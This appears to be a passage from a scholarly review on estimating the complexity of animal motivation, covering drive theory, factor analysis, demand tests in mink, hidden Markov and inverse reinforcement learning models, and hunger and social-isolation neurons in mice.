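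In a series of papers from 1956 on, the British ethologist Robert Hinde argued against this model and against unitary drives in general. Beer (1964) sets out the case in *Ethology*. One objection was that nerve cells don't store impulses and release them later, as a tank does with water. Another was that many behaviours stop when the animal perceives a certain result, whether or not it has used anything up. Experiments on hunger support this. In 1951 M. Kohn, who worked with Miller, put milk directly into rats' stomachs through a tube. The rats then pressed less for food, even though they had done no eating that could drain a reservoir. Their pressing fell further when they drank the milk by mouth, so both the mouth and the stomach contributed.

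Hinde's most relevant objection here was that different measures of the same behaviour were often only partly correlated. An observer can record how often an animal performs a behaviour, how intensely, how soon after a stimulus and for how long, as well as the weakest stimulus that starts the behaviour and the weakest that stops it. If all these measures depended on the level in one reservoir, they should rise and fall together.

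Hinde's work on chaffinches shows how many processes can contribute to one simple change in behaviour. Chaffinches mob a predator by calling and flying around it, and they respond less if they see it repeatedly. To explain this decline, Hinde needed effects that wore off after seconds, after minutes and after weeks. Within each period, some effects strengthened the response and others weakened it, and they could be specific to the predator the bird had seen or more general. A reservoir that empties and refills at a steady rate can't produce this pattern.

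Ethologists responded by using the word "tendency" for the probability that an animal will do something in a given situation, without implying anything about mechanism. Beer compares this to electrical resistance. In Ohm's law, resistance is the ratio of voltage to current, which summarises how the two are related without explaining why. It becomes an explanation only when physicists add a further claim, such as what obstructs the flow of electrons. Similarly, it is circular to say that a tern approaches its nest because its approach tendency is high, if "high" only means that it usually approaches.

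Beer also warns against assuming that behaviours with the same function share a cause. Two ethologists studying terns had used several measures of the tendency to incubate, including how close to the nest a bird landed after an alarm and how readily it left when its mate came to relieve it. In his own work on gulls, Beer found that one such measure could contradict the others. These behaviours all help keep the eggs warm, but selection could have produced several separate mechanisms for doing so. Calling to a lost companion and huddling with others could also depend on separate mechanisms, even in an animal that does both.

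### Correlations that remain when the stimulus is the same

Hinde showed that measures that correlate only partly are a problem for the idea of a unitary drive, but a correlation can also be evidence for a shared variable. In *Black box inference* (1998), Sober proposes testing a model with variables between the observed causes and effects against a model without them, by looking at what happens when the observed causes are held constant.

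Suppose a group of rats all go without water for exactly one day, and an experimenter records whether each one drinks a lot ($R_1$) and presses a lot ($R_2$). If deprivation ($S$) affects the two behaviours by separate routes, then among rats with the same deprivation, knowing how much one drank says nothing about how much it pressed:

$$P(R_1, R_2 \mid S) = P(R_1 \mid S)\,P(R_2 \mid S)$$

Philosophers say that in this case the stimulus screens off one response from the other. But if both behaviours depend on thirst, and some rats are thirstier than others after the same treatment, the responses should remain correlated. Suppose half the rats are very thirsty and have an 80% chance of drinking a lot and an 80% chance of pressing a lot, while the rest have a 20% chance of each. Half of all rats will then drink a lot and half will press a lot, but 34% will do both, compared with 25% if there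 were no shared variable.

The test fails if thirst depends only on the treatment, because rats given the same treatment would then be equally thirsty, leaving no differences in thirst to produce a correlation. It can also produce a false positive, because a lively rat might drink more and press more just as it does more of everything. The experimenter could check for this by measuring something unrelated to water, such as how fast the rat runs in a wheel.

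Correlated behaviours can look quite different. Franks (2019), in *What do animals want?*, reports that the rats most concerned with keeping their surroundings dark, which is safer for a rat, also spent the most time near an unpleasant new object in another test. They were presumably burying it, as rats do in self-defence. The correlation suggests that the two behaviours share an internal variable, but does not show what it is. These rats were also the least stressed, judging by their droppings, so Franks interprets the variable as a motive to secure safety in advance rather than as fear.

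These were also differences between rats, whereas the strength of a drive varies over time within each animal. Some rats might be more safety-minded than others all their lives, even if the two behaviours rise and fall independently in any one rat. To test for a drive, researchers need to measure the same animals repeatedly.

Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, raises a further difficulty, using Sober's proposed test of whether chimpanzees understand what others perceive. Chimpanzees stealing food prefer an opaque tunnel to a transparent one and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. Sober expected the two choices to be correlated if chimpanzees think about what a competitor will notice, and uncorrelated if they have learned separate rules about tunnels and doors. Andrews replies that a chimpanzee could connect the two without any idea of minds, for example by learning that it gets food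 when it goes undetected. This would produce the same correlation, so the test can provide evidence of a shared variable without showing what that variable represents.

Researchers can also compare models by how well they predict new data. Models with fewer adjustable numbers have an advantage because they are less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample. The direct model of the thirst table has nine adjustable numbers. The one-variable model has six links but only five adjustable numbers, because the unit for thirst is arbitrary. On a common criterion developed by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, the one-variable model would score better even if it made the observed data up to about 55 times less probable than the direct model did. Clatterbuck accepts that such criteria show the advantages of models with intervening variables, but argues that they don't provide a way to test for those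 variables.

### Finding variables in sequences of behaviour

Miller knew which causes he was varying. An ethologist who watches animals in a tank or a field has only the behaviours, and may not know how many variables to look for. Factor analysis is a statistical method for this situation. As Glymour (1999) describes it, the method explains correlations among measurements by assuming that each one is a sum of unobserved causes it shares with others and causes of its own:

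$$x_j = \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \lambda_{j2} f_2 + \dots + e_j$$

Here $x_j$ is one measured behaviour, the $f$s are the shared causes, or factors, each $\lambda$ is how strongly a factor affects that behaviour, and $e_j$ is everything specific to that behaviour.

Three behaviours are too few for a real test. They have three pairwise correlations, and a single factor has three strengths to adjust, so it can usually fit them perfectly. Four behaviours have six correlations but only four strengths, which leaves something to check. If one factor is responsible, then

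$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the first two behaviours, and so on. Suppose the factor's correlations with the four behaviours are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlation between any two behaviours is the product of their values, and all three of the products in the equation come to about 0.30. If they differ by more than chance allows, one factor isn't enough.

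The Dutch ethologist P. R. Wiepkema applied factor analysis to the bitterling, a small fish that lays its eggs inside living mussels. A male defends a mussel against rivals and leads females to it. Wiepkema's study, published in 1961, worked roughly like this:

1. He recorded the order in which males performed 12 acts, including chasing, head-butting, quivering, leading a female and snapping at food.
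2. For each pair of acts, he compared how often one followed the other with how often this would happen by chance.
3. He correlated these patterns, so that two acts scored highly if they tended to occur in the company of the same other acts.
4. He looked for the smallest number of factors that would account for most of the correlations.

Three factors accounted for about 90% of the variation. Chasing and head-butting depended mostly on the first, quivering and leading on the second, and snapping on the third. Wiepkema called the factors aggressive, sexual and non-reproductive tendencies.

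The result is evidence that the 12 acts don't need 12 separate drives, but the fish may not have exactly three. Recording more kinds of feeding and fewer kinds of fighting might have produced different factors. The method also can't show whether the shared cause is inside the animal. A male leads and quivers when a female is present and attacks when a rival is, so these acts could cluster because of which fish is nearby. Sober's condition would help, because it requires the acts to still cluster when the male faces the same fish in the same setting each time.

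It is less certain what the factors are than how many there are. An analyst can replace two factors with two mixtures of them, such as their sum and their difference, and fit the data equally well. "Aggression" and "courtship" could then become "general excitement" and "attacking rather than courting". Both descriptions need two variables, so the estimate of motivational complexity stays the same, but the drives they suggest are different.

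### Mapping combinations of causes

Motivational complexity also includes the rules by which variables combine. In *Quantitative Ethology* (1981), David McFarland and Alasdair Houston developed a way to study these rules by representing an animal's state as a point in a space with one axis for each variable. If the axes are hunger and thirst, a meal moves the animal towards lower hunger, and a salty meal also moves it towards greater thirst. The points at which the animal is equally inclined to perform a particular behaviour form a curve, like a contour line on a map, which they called a motivational isocline.

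In an early example from 1955, Gerard Baerends and colleagues tested how a male guppy's courtship depends on his internal state and on the female in front of him. They judged his state from the dark markings on his body, which change as he becomes ready to mate, and they varied the size of the female. A less ready male needed a larger female before he would perform the same display.

The shape of the curve can indicate how the two causes combine. If the strength of courtship is the male's readiness times the female's attractiveness, a readiness of 2 and an attractiveness of 6 have the same effect as 3 and 4, or 4 and 3. These points lie on a curve that never reaches either axis, so a male with no readiness won't court any female. If the causes add up instead, combinations that produce equally strong courtship lie on a straight line, and a male with no readiness could still court a sufficiently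 attractive female.

Unfortunately the shape also depends on the units. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

$$\log(h \times c) = \log h + \log c$$

Nobody knows the natural unit of readiness to mate, so a straight line on a graph doesn't prove that the guppy's brain adds the male's readiness to the effect of the female's size. But if a larger female increased courtship in ready males and reduced it in unready ones, no rescaling of the axes could turn the result into a simple sum. An experimenter therefore learns most about the combining rule from reversals like this.

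Researchers also have to choose the axes beforehand. Two axes may be enough to predict whether a dove eats or drinks next even if they leave out fear, tiredness and the time of day, because the experimenter kept these constant. The axes may not be independent, either. For example, rats short of water eat less dry food, so an experimenter who measures their hunger by how much they eat will also be measuring thirst.

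### Deprivation and rebound

Animals sometimes perform a behaviour more after a period without it, even though Lorenz was wrong about reservoirs. Hens deprived of loose material for dustbathing start sooner and bathe for longer when they get some. Young rats kept alone for a while play-fight more when they meet another rat. This rebound is evidence that something inside the animal builds up, or fails to run down, while the animal can't perform the behaviour.

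By varying the length of deprivation, researchers can estimate how quickly the variable changes. They can also test whether two behaviours depend on the same variable. Suppose isolated monkeys groom and huddle more after they rejoin their group. If letting them huddle first removes the increase in grooming, one variable may control both. If grooming still increases just as much, there are probably at least two variables. Researchers would have to rule out that the monkeys groom less just because huddling has used up their time or made them sleepy.

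Deprivation is a poor test of drives that depend on outside events. A mouse that has met no hawks for a month does not flee more when it sees one, even if its tendency to flee is inherited. A rebound, where an animal does more of something after being deprived of it, can also have other causes. A hen given dustbathing material after weeks on a wire floor might be interested in it partly out of curiosity, because it is new to her. Giving a second group of hens an unfamiliar object that they can't bathe in would show how much novelty contributes.

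### The price an animal will pay

Animal welfare researchers often want to know how strongly an animal wants something. They borrow a method from economics and make the animal work for access, usually by pushing a heavy door or pressing a lever many times.

Georgia Mason and colleagues (2001) gave 16 farmed mink access to seven compartments. One had a pool of water, one was empty, and the others had items such as a second nest, a raised platform, toys or a tunnel. The mink had to push through a weighted door to reach each compartment, and the researchers increased the weights in stages. They then compared the total effort the mink put into reaching each compartment, the heaviest door they would push, and how quickly their visits fell as the weights increased. By these measures, the mink valued the pool most. When the researchers shut them out of it for a day, the mink produced more cortisol,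 a stress hormone, and the researchers could not distinguish this rise from the one caused by a day without food. Breeders had kept mink in captivity for about 70 generations, so the demand for water had persisted long after the animals had any use for it.

The experiment shows that farmed mink strongly want the pool, but not how many variables produce the demand. A mink might use a pool to swim, look for prey, cool down or have something to do, and each of these could have its own drive. The ability to rank all seven compartments doesn't imply a single drive either. A rat that is hungry and thirsty can choose between food and water, so it must have some way to compare them, but hunger and thirst remain separate.

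Researchers can learn more by varying the work an animal must do for two resources at once. Steffen Hansen and Margit Bak Jensen (2006) found that mink would also work for a running wheel. Suppose a mink visits the pool 20 times a day when the wheel requires a lot of work and 8 times when it requires none. The wheel would then partly substitute for the pool, which suggests that both serve some shared motive, perhaps for activity. If the work required for the wheel didn't affect the number of pool visits, the motives would look more separate. An experimenter would have to allow for the limited time in a day, because a mink can't swim while it is on the wheel.

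Any test of this kind also depends on what the animal knows. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), Bennett points out that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we assume something about what it thinks, and vice versa. Wanting food, warmth or a mate could each explain why an animal climbed a tree, if it thought it would find that thing there. A mink that doesn't push a door might not want what is behind it, or might not have learned what is there. Bennett's solution is to study many situations together. The animal's beliefs should depend on what it can sense, and its desires should stay the same or change slowly, so one explanation has to fit a long series of choices.

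Franks argues that making animals work for access also undervalues, by design, opportunities to learn, explore and choose, because an animal must already have these to take part. The method can compare a pool with a platform, but it can't compare a life with choices to a life without them. The economic model also assumes that animals prefer to avoid effort, yet animals of many species will work for food even when the same food is freely available. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by giving an animal an experience in a particular place, such as letting a hamster mate there, and later recording how much time it spends in that place when nothing is offered.

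### Preferences that change with season, age and housing

Wants also vary with conditions that an experimenter may not think to record. Franks notes that researchers have known from the start that the strength of a preference changes with time of day, season and age. Preferences can even reverse. Experiments in the 1960s found that rats would work hard for opioids, but later studies found that rats in large, complex housing with company avoided them. Pigs and horses with poor welfare may show no interest in sugar water, which most researchers had assumed was rewarding for any animal.

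A shift like this could mean that the animal has an additional drive, or just that an existing one has become stronger or weaker. Miller's table can help distinguish these, because season and housing can be added as causes alongside deprivation. A male stickleback ignores other males in winter and attacks them in spring, when he also builds a nest and courts females. If one variable explains all three behaviours, males whose hormones rise further should do more of each, and any two conditions that produce the same amount of fighting should produce the same amount of nest-building. If moving a male to a new tank reduces his courtship but leaves his fighting unchanged, the explanation needs at least two variables.

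Some desires change too fast for this kind of test. Bennett thinks quick changes are manageable if they follow something an observer can see, as when an animal stops looking for food after a large meal. An animal whose desires changed rapidly without any outward sign would be impossible to predict, and no experiment on its behaviour alone could show how many drives it has.

Comparisons between species make the problem worse, because the same conditions can put two animals in very different states. A barren cage may hardly affect a snail but leave a rat with poor welfare. If the rat then works less hard for company than it would in a better cage, a biologist could mistake an effect of housing for a difference in inherited drives. Testing each species in several kinds of housing and at several times of year would reduce this risk and show whether the measures still vary together as housing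 and season change.

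## Fitting models of hidden states and rewards

A rat's hunger can change several times in an hour, and often nobody has recorded when it last ate. Statistical models can estimate such changes from behaviour alone, and some also estimate what the animal values at each moment. The number of states or rewards in a fitted model depends partly on how long the researchers recorded and what they assumed, so it is not a direct count of the animal's drives.

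### Inferring a state that nobody can see

A hidden Markov model assumes that an animal is always in one of a fixed number of unobservable states. Each state has a probability for every action and a probability of switching to each of the other states. Biologists have interpreted such states as motivational since the 1990s.

Suppose someone notes once a minute whether a rat is eating, and the rat follows these probabilities:

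| State | Eats | Doesn't eat | Stays in the same state for the next minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Sated | 20% | 80% | 90% |

The rat eats in the first minute, stops in the second and eats again in the third. If both states were equally likely beforehand, the model works out the second minute like this:

1. Eating is four times as likely in a hungry rat, so the rat was hungry in the first minute with a probability of 80%.
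2. It may have switched since, which lowers the probability for the second minute to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%.
3. It didn't eat in the second minute, which lowers the probability to 42%.
4. It ate in the third. States usually last, so this is also evidence about the minute before, and it raises the probability to 67%.

Under the model, the rat was therefore probably still hungry during the minute when it didn't eat. Researchers don't know the probabilities in the table beforehand, so they have a computer adjust them until the recorded sequence is as likely as possible.

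The basic model makes two assumptions that are doubtful for hunger. It assumes that the chance of switching states does not depend on how long the current state has lasted, so a rat that has been hungry for an hour is no more likely to become sated in the next minute than one that has just become hungry. It also assumes that the rat's actions do not affect its state, but real rats become sated by eating.

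A state is also different from a variable. A model of a rat that can be hungry or not, and thirsty or not, needs four states to cover the combinations, and three such variables need eight. A model might also divide one gradual variable, such as hunger, into mild, moderate and severe states. Motivational complexity is the number of variables, which the number of states does not directly measure.

### Choosing the number of states

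Adding a hidden state to a model never worsens its best fit to a recording, so researchers need another way to decide how many states to use. One method is to fit the model to part of the data and test how well it predicts the rest. For example, *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis* held back about a fifth of the mice's sessions at a time and compared models by the probability each gave to those sessions.

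Another method is to charge the model for each number it has to estimate. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, discuss the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

$$\text{BIC} = -2\log L + p\log T$$

Here $L$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data, $p$ is the number of estimated values and $T$ is the number of observations. The preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC. Akaike's criterion has the same form but adds 2 for each estimated value instead of $\log T$.

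The penalty for an extra state grows slowly with the length of the recording, while the benefit can grow in proportion to that length. With two possible actions, a model with two states has four values to estimate and a model with three has nine. If a third state made each minute's behaviour about 0.5% more probable, it would add about 0.005 to $\log L$ per minute.

| Minutes recorded | Gain in $\log L$ from a third state | Gain that BIC requires | States chosen |
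|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 17.3 | 2 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 20.7 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 23.0 | 3 |

Every row describes the same rat, but an observer would report two states after recording it for a day and three after recording it for a week.

Sometimes the longer recording gives the better answer because it captures a real state that the animal rarely enters. But the extra state may instead make up for something the model left out. Pohle and colleagues simulated several such omissions, including outliers, changes over time, differences between individuals, and states whose chance of ending depends on how long they have lasted. They found that additional states can "mop up" the neglected structure, and that both BIC and Akaike's criterion tend to choose too many states. If a rat eats more at night, for instance, a model that ignores the time of day might fit better with separate states for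 night-time and daytime hunger.

No model fully describes a real animal, so a long enough recording may always justify adding another state. Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formal criterion can reliably choose a sensible number of states. They recommend using such criteria as a guide, along with the purpose of the study, knowledge of the species and checks on where the model fits badly. This advice is reasonable, but it means the number partly reflects what the researchers expected. If a biologist expects a simple drive and accepts two states because they are easy to interpret, the result is not independent evidence that the drive is simple.

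### Hidden states in flies, mice and monkeys

In an early study that linked hidden states to an animal's responses, Adam Calhoun, Jonathan Pillow and Mala Murthy (2019) analysed 2,765 minutes of courtship by 276 pairs of fruit flies. At each moment the male either produced one of three kinds of song or was silent. The researchers tried to predict which he would do from 17 measures of how the two flies were moving, and gave each hidden state its own rule connecting these measures to the song.

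A model with three states predicted new data best. Adding a fourth state did not clearly improve the predictions, and adding a fifth made them worse. The three-state model captured about 85% of the information that the average frequency of each song left unexplained, while a model with a single rule captured about 15%. This comparison makes the hidden states look more useful than they are, because flies tend to continue whatever they are singing, and a hidden Markov model that ignored the cues did almost as well. Predicting when a male would change his song was a harder test. The three-state model captured 53% of the remaining information about these changes, and the model without cues did worse than the averages alone.

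In one state the male was usually close to the female, in another he was chasing her, and in the third, which the researchers called "whatever", he was mostly slow and facing away. He could produce every kind of song in all three states, but he responded to the cues differently in each. For example, moving faster made one type of song more likely when he was close and less likely when he was chasing. Most states lasted between a few tenths of a second and a few seconds. All three are presumably ways of courting within a single drive to mate, so the number of hidden states can be much larger than the number of drives.

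In *Inferring internal states across mice and monkeys using facial features*, Tlaie, Abd El Hay and colleagues (2025) compared seven mice and two macaques on the same task, moving through a virtual meadow towards one of two leaf shapes. They used each animal's facial movements in the quarter of a second before the shapes appeared to predict how quickly it would react. With only one internal state, the predictions were worse than guessing. The researchers chose the number of states that brought the largest single improvement on held-out data, which was three for mice and four for monkeys.

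Finding one more state in monkeys than in mice doesn't show that monkeys have more complicated internal states. The model had more trials for monkeys (20,459, against 12,714 for mice) and more facial features (18, against 9). A fairer comparison would use the same number of trials and equally informative features from each species. Even then, a difference of one state between seven mice and two monkeys would be weak evidence.

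Glukhova, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing the spotlight*, studied a similar task in 3 mice, 2 monkeys and 11 humans. They combined two models, one that divided trials into fast and slow and one that divided them into accurate and inaccurate. Every species therefore had four states by design, so the matching number is not evidence that the species are alike. How long the states lasted is more informative. The average was between 6.2 and 6.9 trials in all three species, but it depended partly on the analysis. The researchers averaged each measure over five trials to reduce noise, and the states lasted proportionally longer when they averaged over more trials.

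Their design also shows how four states can come from two variables. In mice and humans, switches in speed did not appear to be coordinated with switches in accuracy, so two separate variables describe these species better than four unrelated states. In monkeys there was some coordination. The researchers also fitted a single four-state model to all the measures, but found the result hard to interpret.

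Agreement between individuals is better evidence that states are real than a good fit to one pooled data set. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* fitted a four-state model to 37 mice separately, and most showed the same four states: engaged-left, engaged-right, biased-left and biased-right. But the model assumed four states for every mouse, and the labels correspond to the two sides of the task, so mice choosing among three options might have shown more states.

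### Inferring what an animal values

A hidden Markov model describes what an animal tends to do in each state, but not what it is trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function from the animal's choices. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Stuart Russell suggested when he introduced the method that it could provide models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand.

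The method needs an assumption about how values lead to choices. The usual one is that the animal generally picks better options but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes costly mistakes less often:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}} \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

In the first formula, $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. $Q$ is the total value of an action. The second formula calculates it from the immediate reward $R$ and the value $V$ of each possible next situation, weighted by the probability $T$ of reaching it. $\gamma$ is at most 1, and smaller values make later rewards count for less. Researchers search for the $R$ that makes the recorded choices most probable.

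Suppose a mouse at a junction takes the path to water nine times in ten. Then $e^{\beta\,\Delta Q}$ must be 9, where $\Delta Q$ is the difference in value between the paths, so $\beta\,\Delta Q$ is about 2.2. The path to water is therefore worth 2.2 units more than the other if $\beta$ is 1, but only 1.1 units more if $\beta$ is 2. We can't tell from the choices alone whether the mouse wants the water a lot and often makes mistakes, or wants it less and chooses carefully.

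A reward function is often much shorter than a description of the behaviour it produces, as with AlphaZero, so its length is an attractive measure of motivational complexity. In a maze with 127 places, naming the one place that has water takes about 7 bits. If each place offered three ways to go, listing the best move from every place would take about 200 bits.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) applied the method to recordings of two groups of ten mice that spent seven hours in the dark in a maze of this size. One group was short of water. The method combined hidden states with rewards, so that a mouse could pursue one goal for a while and then switch to another. In the thirsty group, it found one state in which mice went directly to the water port and another in which they returned to the entrance and stayed there. The paper calls these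 states "thirsty" and "tired". Mice with enough water also had a "tired" state, but in their other state, which the paper calls "exploring", they lingered in the maze.

The water restriction supports the label "thirsty", because the state appeared in the group whose thirst the experimenters had increased, but they did not change how tired the mice were. In this maze a mouse could collect water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that left the port after drinking might still have been thirsty but known that the port was empty.

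A newer method, described in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), learns how much of the animal's recent history affects its switches between goals. On ten water-restricted mice in the same kind of maze, it predicted held-out moves slightly better than an earlier method, with an average log-likelihood of −0.65 versus −0.73. If these are natural logarithms averaged over moves, the models typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52% and 48%, respectively. The paper uses three states (seeking water, going home and exploring) because the task contained only two obvious events and predictive accuracy levelled off from four states onwards.

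One analysis describes thirsty mice in this maze as having two goals, and another describes them as having three. Researchers labelled the same return to the entrance "tired" in the first analysis and "homing" in the second. Both methods can find where the mice went and when they changed direction, but the researchers decided which motive to attribute to them.

A recovered reward is also hard to check, since nobody knows the true one. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) compares its results for the maze with a map on which the researchers had placed the rewards by hand. Its method matched that map better than a standard method did when both divided the recordings in the same way. This usefully tests whether a method finds the rewards that experimenters expect, but it would count against a method that correctly found an unexpected one.

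### When different rewards fit the same behaviour

Some of the ambiguity in a fitted reward is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change which action is best. Other ambiguity disappears with more experiments. If a mouse always turns left towards water, it could value the water or the left-hand passage, and moving the water to the right would help to show which.

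Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a third kind, which more experiments may not remove. They were writing about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but the reasoning applies equally to a biologist watching a mouse. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi$, and looks for pairs that satisfy

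$$p(R) = \pi$$

Every reward function belongs to some planner-reward pair that fits, because a planner could ignore the reward and still produce $\pi$. Suppose a mouse at a junction turns left to the water when thirsty and right to its nest when sated. The first row below shows how most people would explain this, and the others adapt Armstrong and Mindermann's examples.

| What the mouse values | How it chooses |
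|---|---|
| Water when thirsty, its nest when sated | Takes the better option |
| Nothing | Turns left when thirsty and right when sated, whatever it values |
| Turning left when thirsty and right when sated | Takes the better option |
| Avoiding exactly those turns | Takes the worse option |

All four rows predict the same turns. One might expect simplicity to rule out the last three, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and reason as follows:

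1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour, so a pair that fits can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra instructions turn a full description of the behaviour into any of the last three explanations, so these are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. A reasonable explanation has to separate the agent's goals from its errors, which probably takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

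They prove the first two steps for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture, which they support with examples from human behaviour. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to specify the strength of this bias separately for chocolate and for wine, and people disagree about what counts as a bias.

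They also show that any explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. If the data fit a mouse that values water and chooses well, they also fit one that hates water and always picks what it likes least. Selection doesn't favour one mouse over the other, since both drink. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give an agent what it values, but it matters little for estimating complexity, because a reward function and its negative take almost the same number of bits to describe.

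The second and third rows are a bigger problem for estimating complexity. In the second, the mouse's reward function is empty and all the complexity is in the planner. In the third, the reward function is as complex as all of the mouse's behaviour. An observer could therefore describe the same mouse's drives as trivially simple or extremely complex and make the same predictions either way.

Critics reply that this argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and a degenerate theory could have no starting conditions and one law listing everything that happens. Few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Critics also object to the third step. A reasonable explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, as it would be if the animal worked that way. The degenerate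 explanations would then be slightly longer, because they are built from the behaviour.

The objection to the third step seems right, since showing that a reasonable explanation is complex doesn't show that a simpler one exists. But the critics haven't shown that the reasonable explanation is the shortest, and even if it were shorter by a few instructions, that would be a weak reason to choose it. The comparison with physics is less convincing, because physicists already have theories that clearly separate laws from starting conditions, whereas an animal's brain may not have one part that holds values and another that plans.

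Simplicity is still useful for describing the behaviour. Suppose a mouse finds water in 100 mazes with different layouts. "Goes to the water" is much shorter than a list of 100 routes, and it also predicts what the mouse will do in the next maze. This is good evidence that something inside the mouse directs it towards water. But the mouse might value water, or it might have a planner that heads for water whatever the mouse values.

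### What experiments and assumptions can recover

An observer can learn more about why an animal makes a choice by assuming that one part of the explanation stays the same while an experiment changes the other. For example, a pigeon might take one seed now over three seeds in ten seconds because it wants the extra seeds very little, or because it discounts anything delayed. An experimenter could add a minute to both delays. If the pigeon values $n$ seeds after $d$ seconds at $n/(1+d)$, the single seed is worth 1 and the three seeds about 0.27 before the change. With the extra minute, they are worth about 0.016 and 0.042, so the pigeon switches to the three seeds.

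A pigeon that discounted by the same fraction every second would never switch, whatever value it placed on seeds. So if the value of a seed stays the same, the switch is evidence about how the pigeon plans. Armstrong and Mindermann cite methods that estimate such biases together with preferences. They call the assumptions needed to do this "normative", because these assumptions express a view of what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake, and observation alone can't supply them.

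A model's assumptions can change which motivations we infer from behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020) starts from how animals would move if they exerted no control and treats any departure from this as effort they are willing to make. A fish that holds its place against the current therefore reveals much more about what it wants than one that drifts with it. If we used a model that treated all movements as equally easy, we could infer that the drifting fish wanted to go downstream.

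The beliefs attributed to animals need similar limits. Without them, as Bennett points out in *How to read minds in behavior* (1991), an observer could say that an animal screams because it wants to eat an eagle and thinks the scream will make the eagle fall dead. In the maze, a mouse that has not yet found the water port will look as if it doesn't want water. Researchers could reduce this problem by leaving out data from the early hours or by modelling what each mouse has learned.

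Comparisons between species need the most care, because species may differ in how they plan as well as in what they find rewarding. Suppose a mouse plans three moves ahead, a monkey plans ten, and both like fruit equally. If the fruit is five moves away, the monkey will go to it and the mouse will wander. Researchers who fitted a model that assumed both animals plan equally far ahead would conclude that only the monkey wanted the fruit, and might credit it with an extra drive. Before comparing rewards, they could measure how far ahead each species plans, using something both are known to want, such as water after a day without it.

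## Checking the inference against nervous systems

Animals that make the same choices may still differ inside, and brain measurements can sometimes reveal differences that behaviour hides. Researchers can also test causes directly. In optogenetics, they give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, then use light to switch those neurons on or off. Finding that a small group of neurons controls a behaviour does not show that the drive behind it is simple, because those neurons may control a much larger system, as the sea slug's egg-laying hormone does.

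### A switch for hunger

AgRP neurons, named after one of the chemicals they release, are a small group of cells in the hypothalamus that become more active as a mouse goes without food. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* describes an experiment on four mice that had learned to lick for liquid food. In 11 sessions, after the mice had eaten enough and stopped licking, stimulating these neurons made them lick more. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* reports that animals stop eating or starve when the neurons are silenced.

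These results show that the neurons can start a meal, but they don't show that hunger has few parts. By one recent count, the mouse brain has 5,322 cell types, so an instruction specifying which type to stimulate needs only about 12 bits. The instruction would be just as short whether the neurons controlled a single muscle or half the brain.

Much of the system lies upstream of AgRP neurons. *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* explains that these neurons have receptors for leptin, a hormone from fat cells that makes the neurons less active. They also respond to ghrelin (a hormone released mainly by the stomach), low blood sugar and taste. Downstream, they release three chemicals that inhibit cells inside and outside the hypothalamus. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports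 that stimulating AgRP neurons makes mice look for food as well as eat it. To do this, a mouse has to recognise food, find its way to it and avoid predators, which takes many other neurons.

Most of those neurons also serve other drives. A thirsty mouse walks to water using the same circuits that a hungry mouse uses to reach food, so counting them as part of hunger would be misleading. A fairer estimate would count only what hunger adds to the rest of the brain, such as the leptin receptors and the connections from AgRP neurons to their targets, which is still much more than the switch.

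Stimulating AgRP neurons increases both searching and eating, which supports the idea that one variable lies behind several measures of hunger. But that variable can't simply be how active the neurons are. When a hungry mouse sees or smells food, their activity drops within seconds, often before the first bite, and stays low throughout the meal. A researcher who relied on that activity during a meal would wrongly conclude that the mouse wasn't hungry. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* proposes that NPY, a chemical the neurons release, has a lasting effect that keeps the mouse eating.

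Hunger can also persist without these neurons. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that mice starve if researchers destroy the cells in adulthood, but eat almost normally if researchers destroy them soon after birth. Some of the neurons' connections form only about a week after birth, so a young brain may still develop another way to control eating.

### The need for company in mice

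Mice that have spent time alone seek more contact when they meet other mice again. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, looked for the neurons behind this rebound. They separated adult sisters for up to five days, then reunited them for ten minutes. They used only females because males may fight or try to mate.

The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent together, although isolation beyond five days had no further effect. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days. Isolated mice showed no extra interest in a new object and no more anxiety than usual, which makes curiosity and general stress poor explanations for the extra time together.

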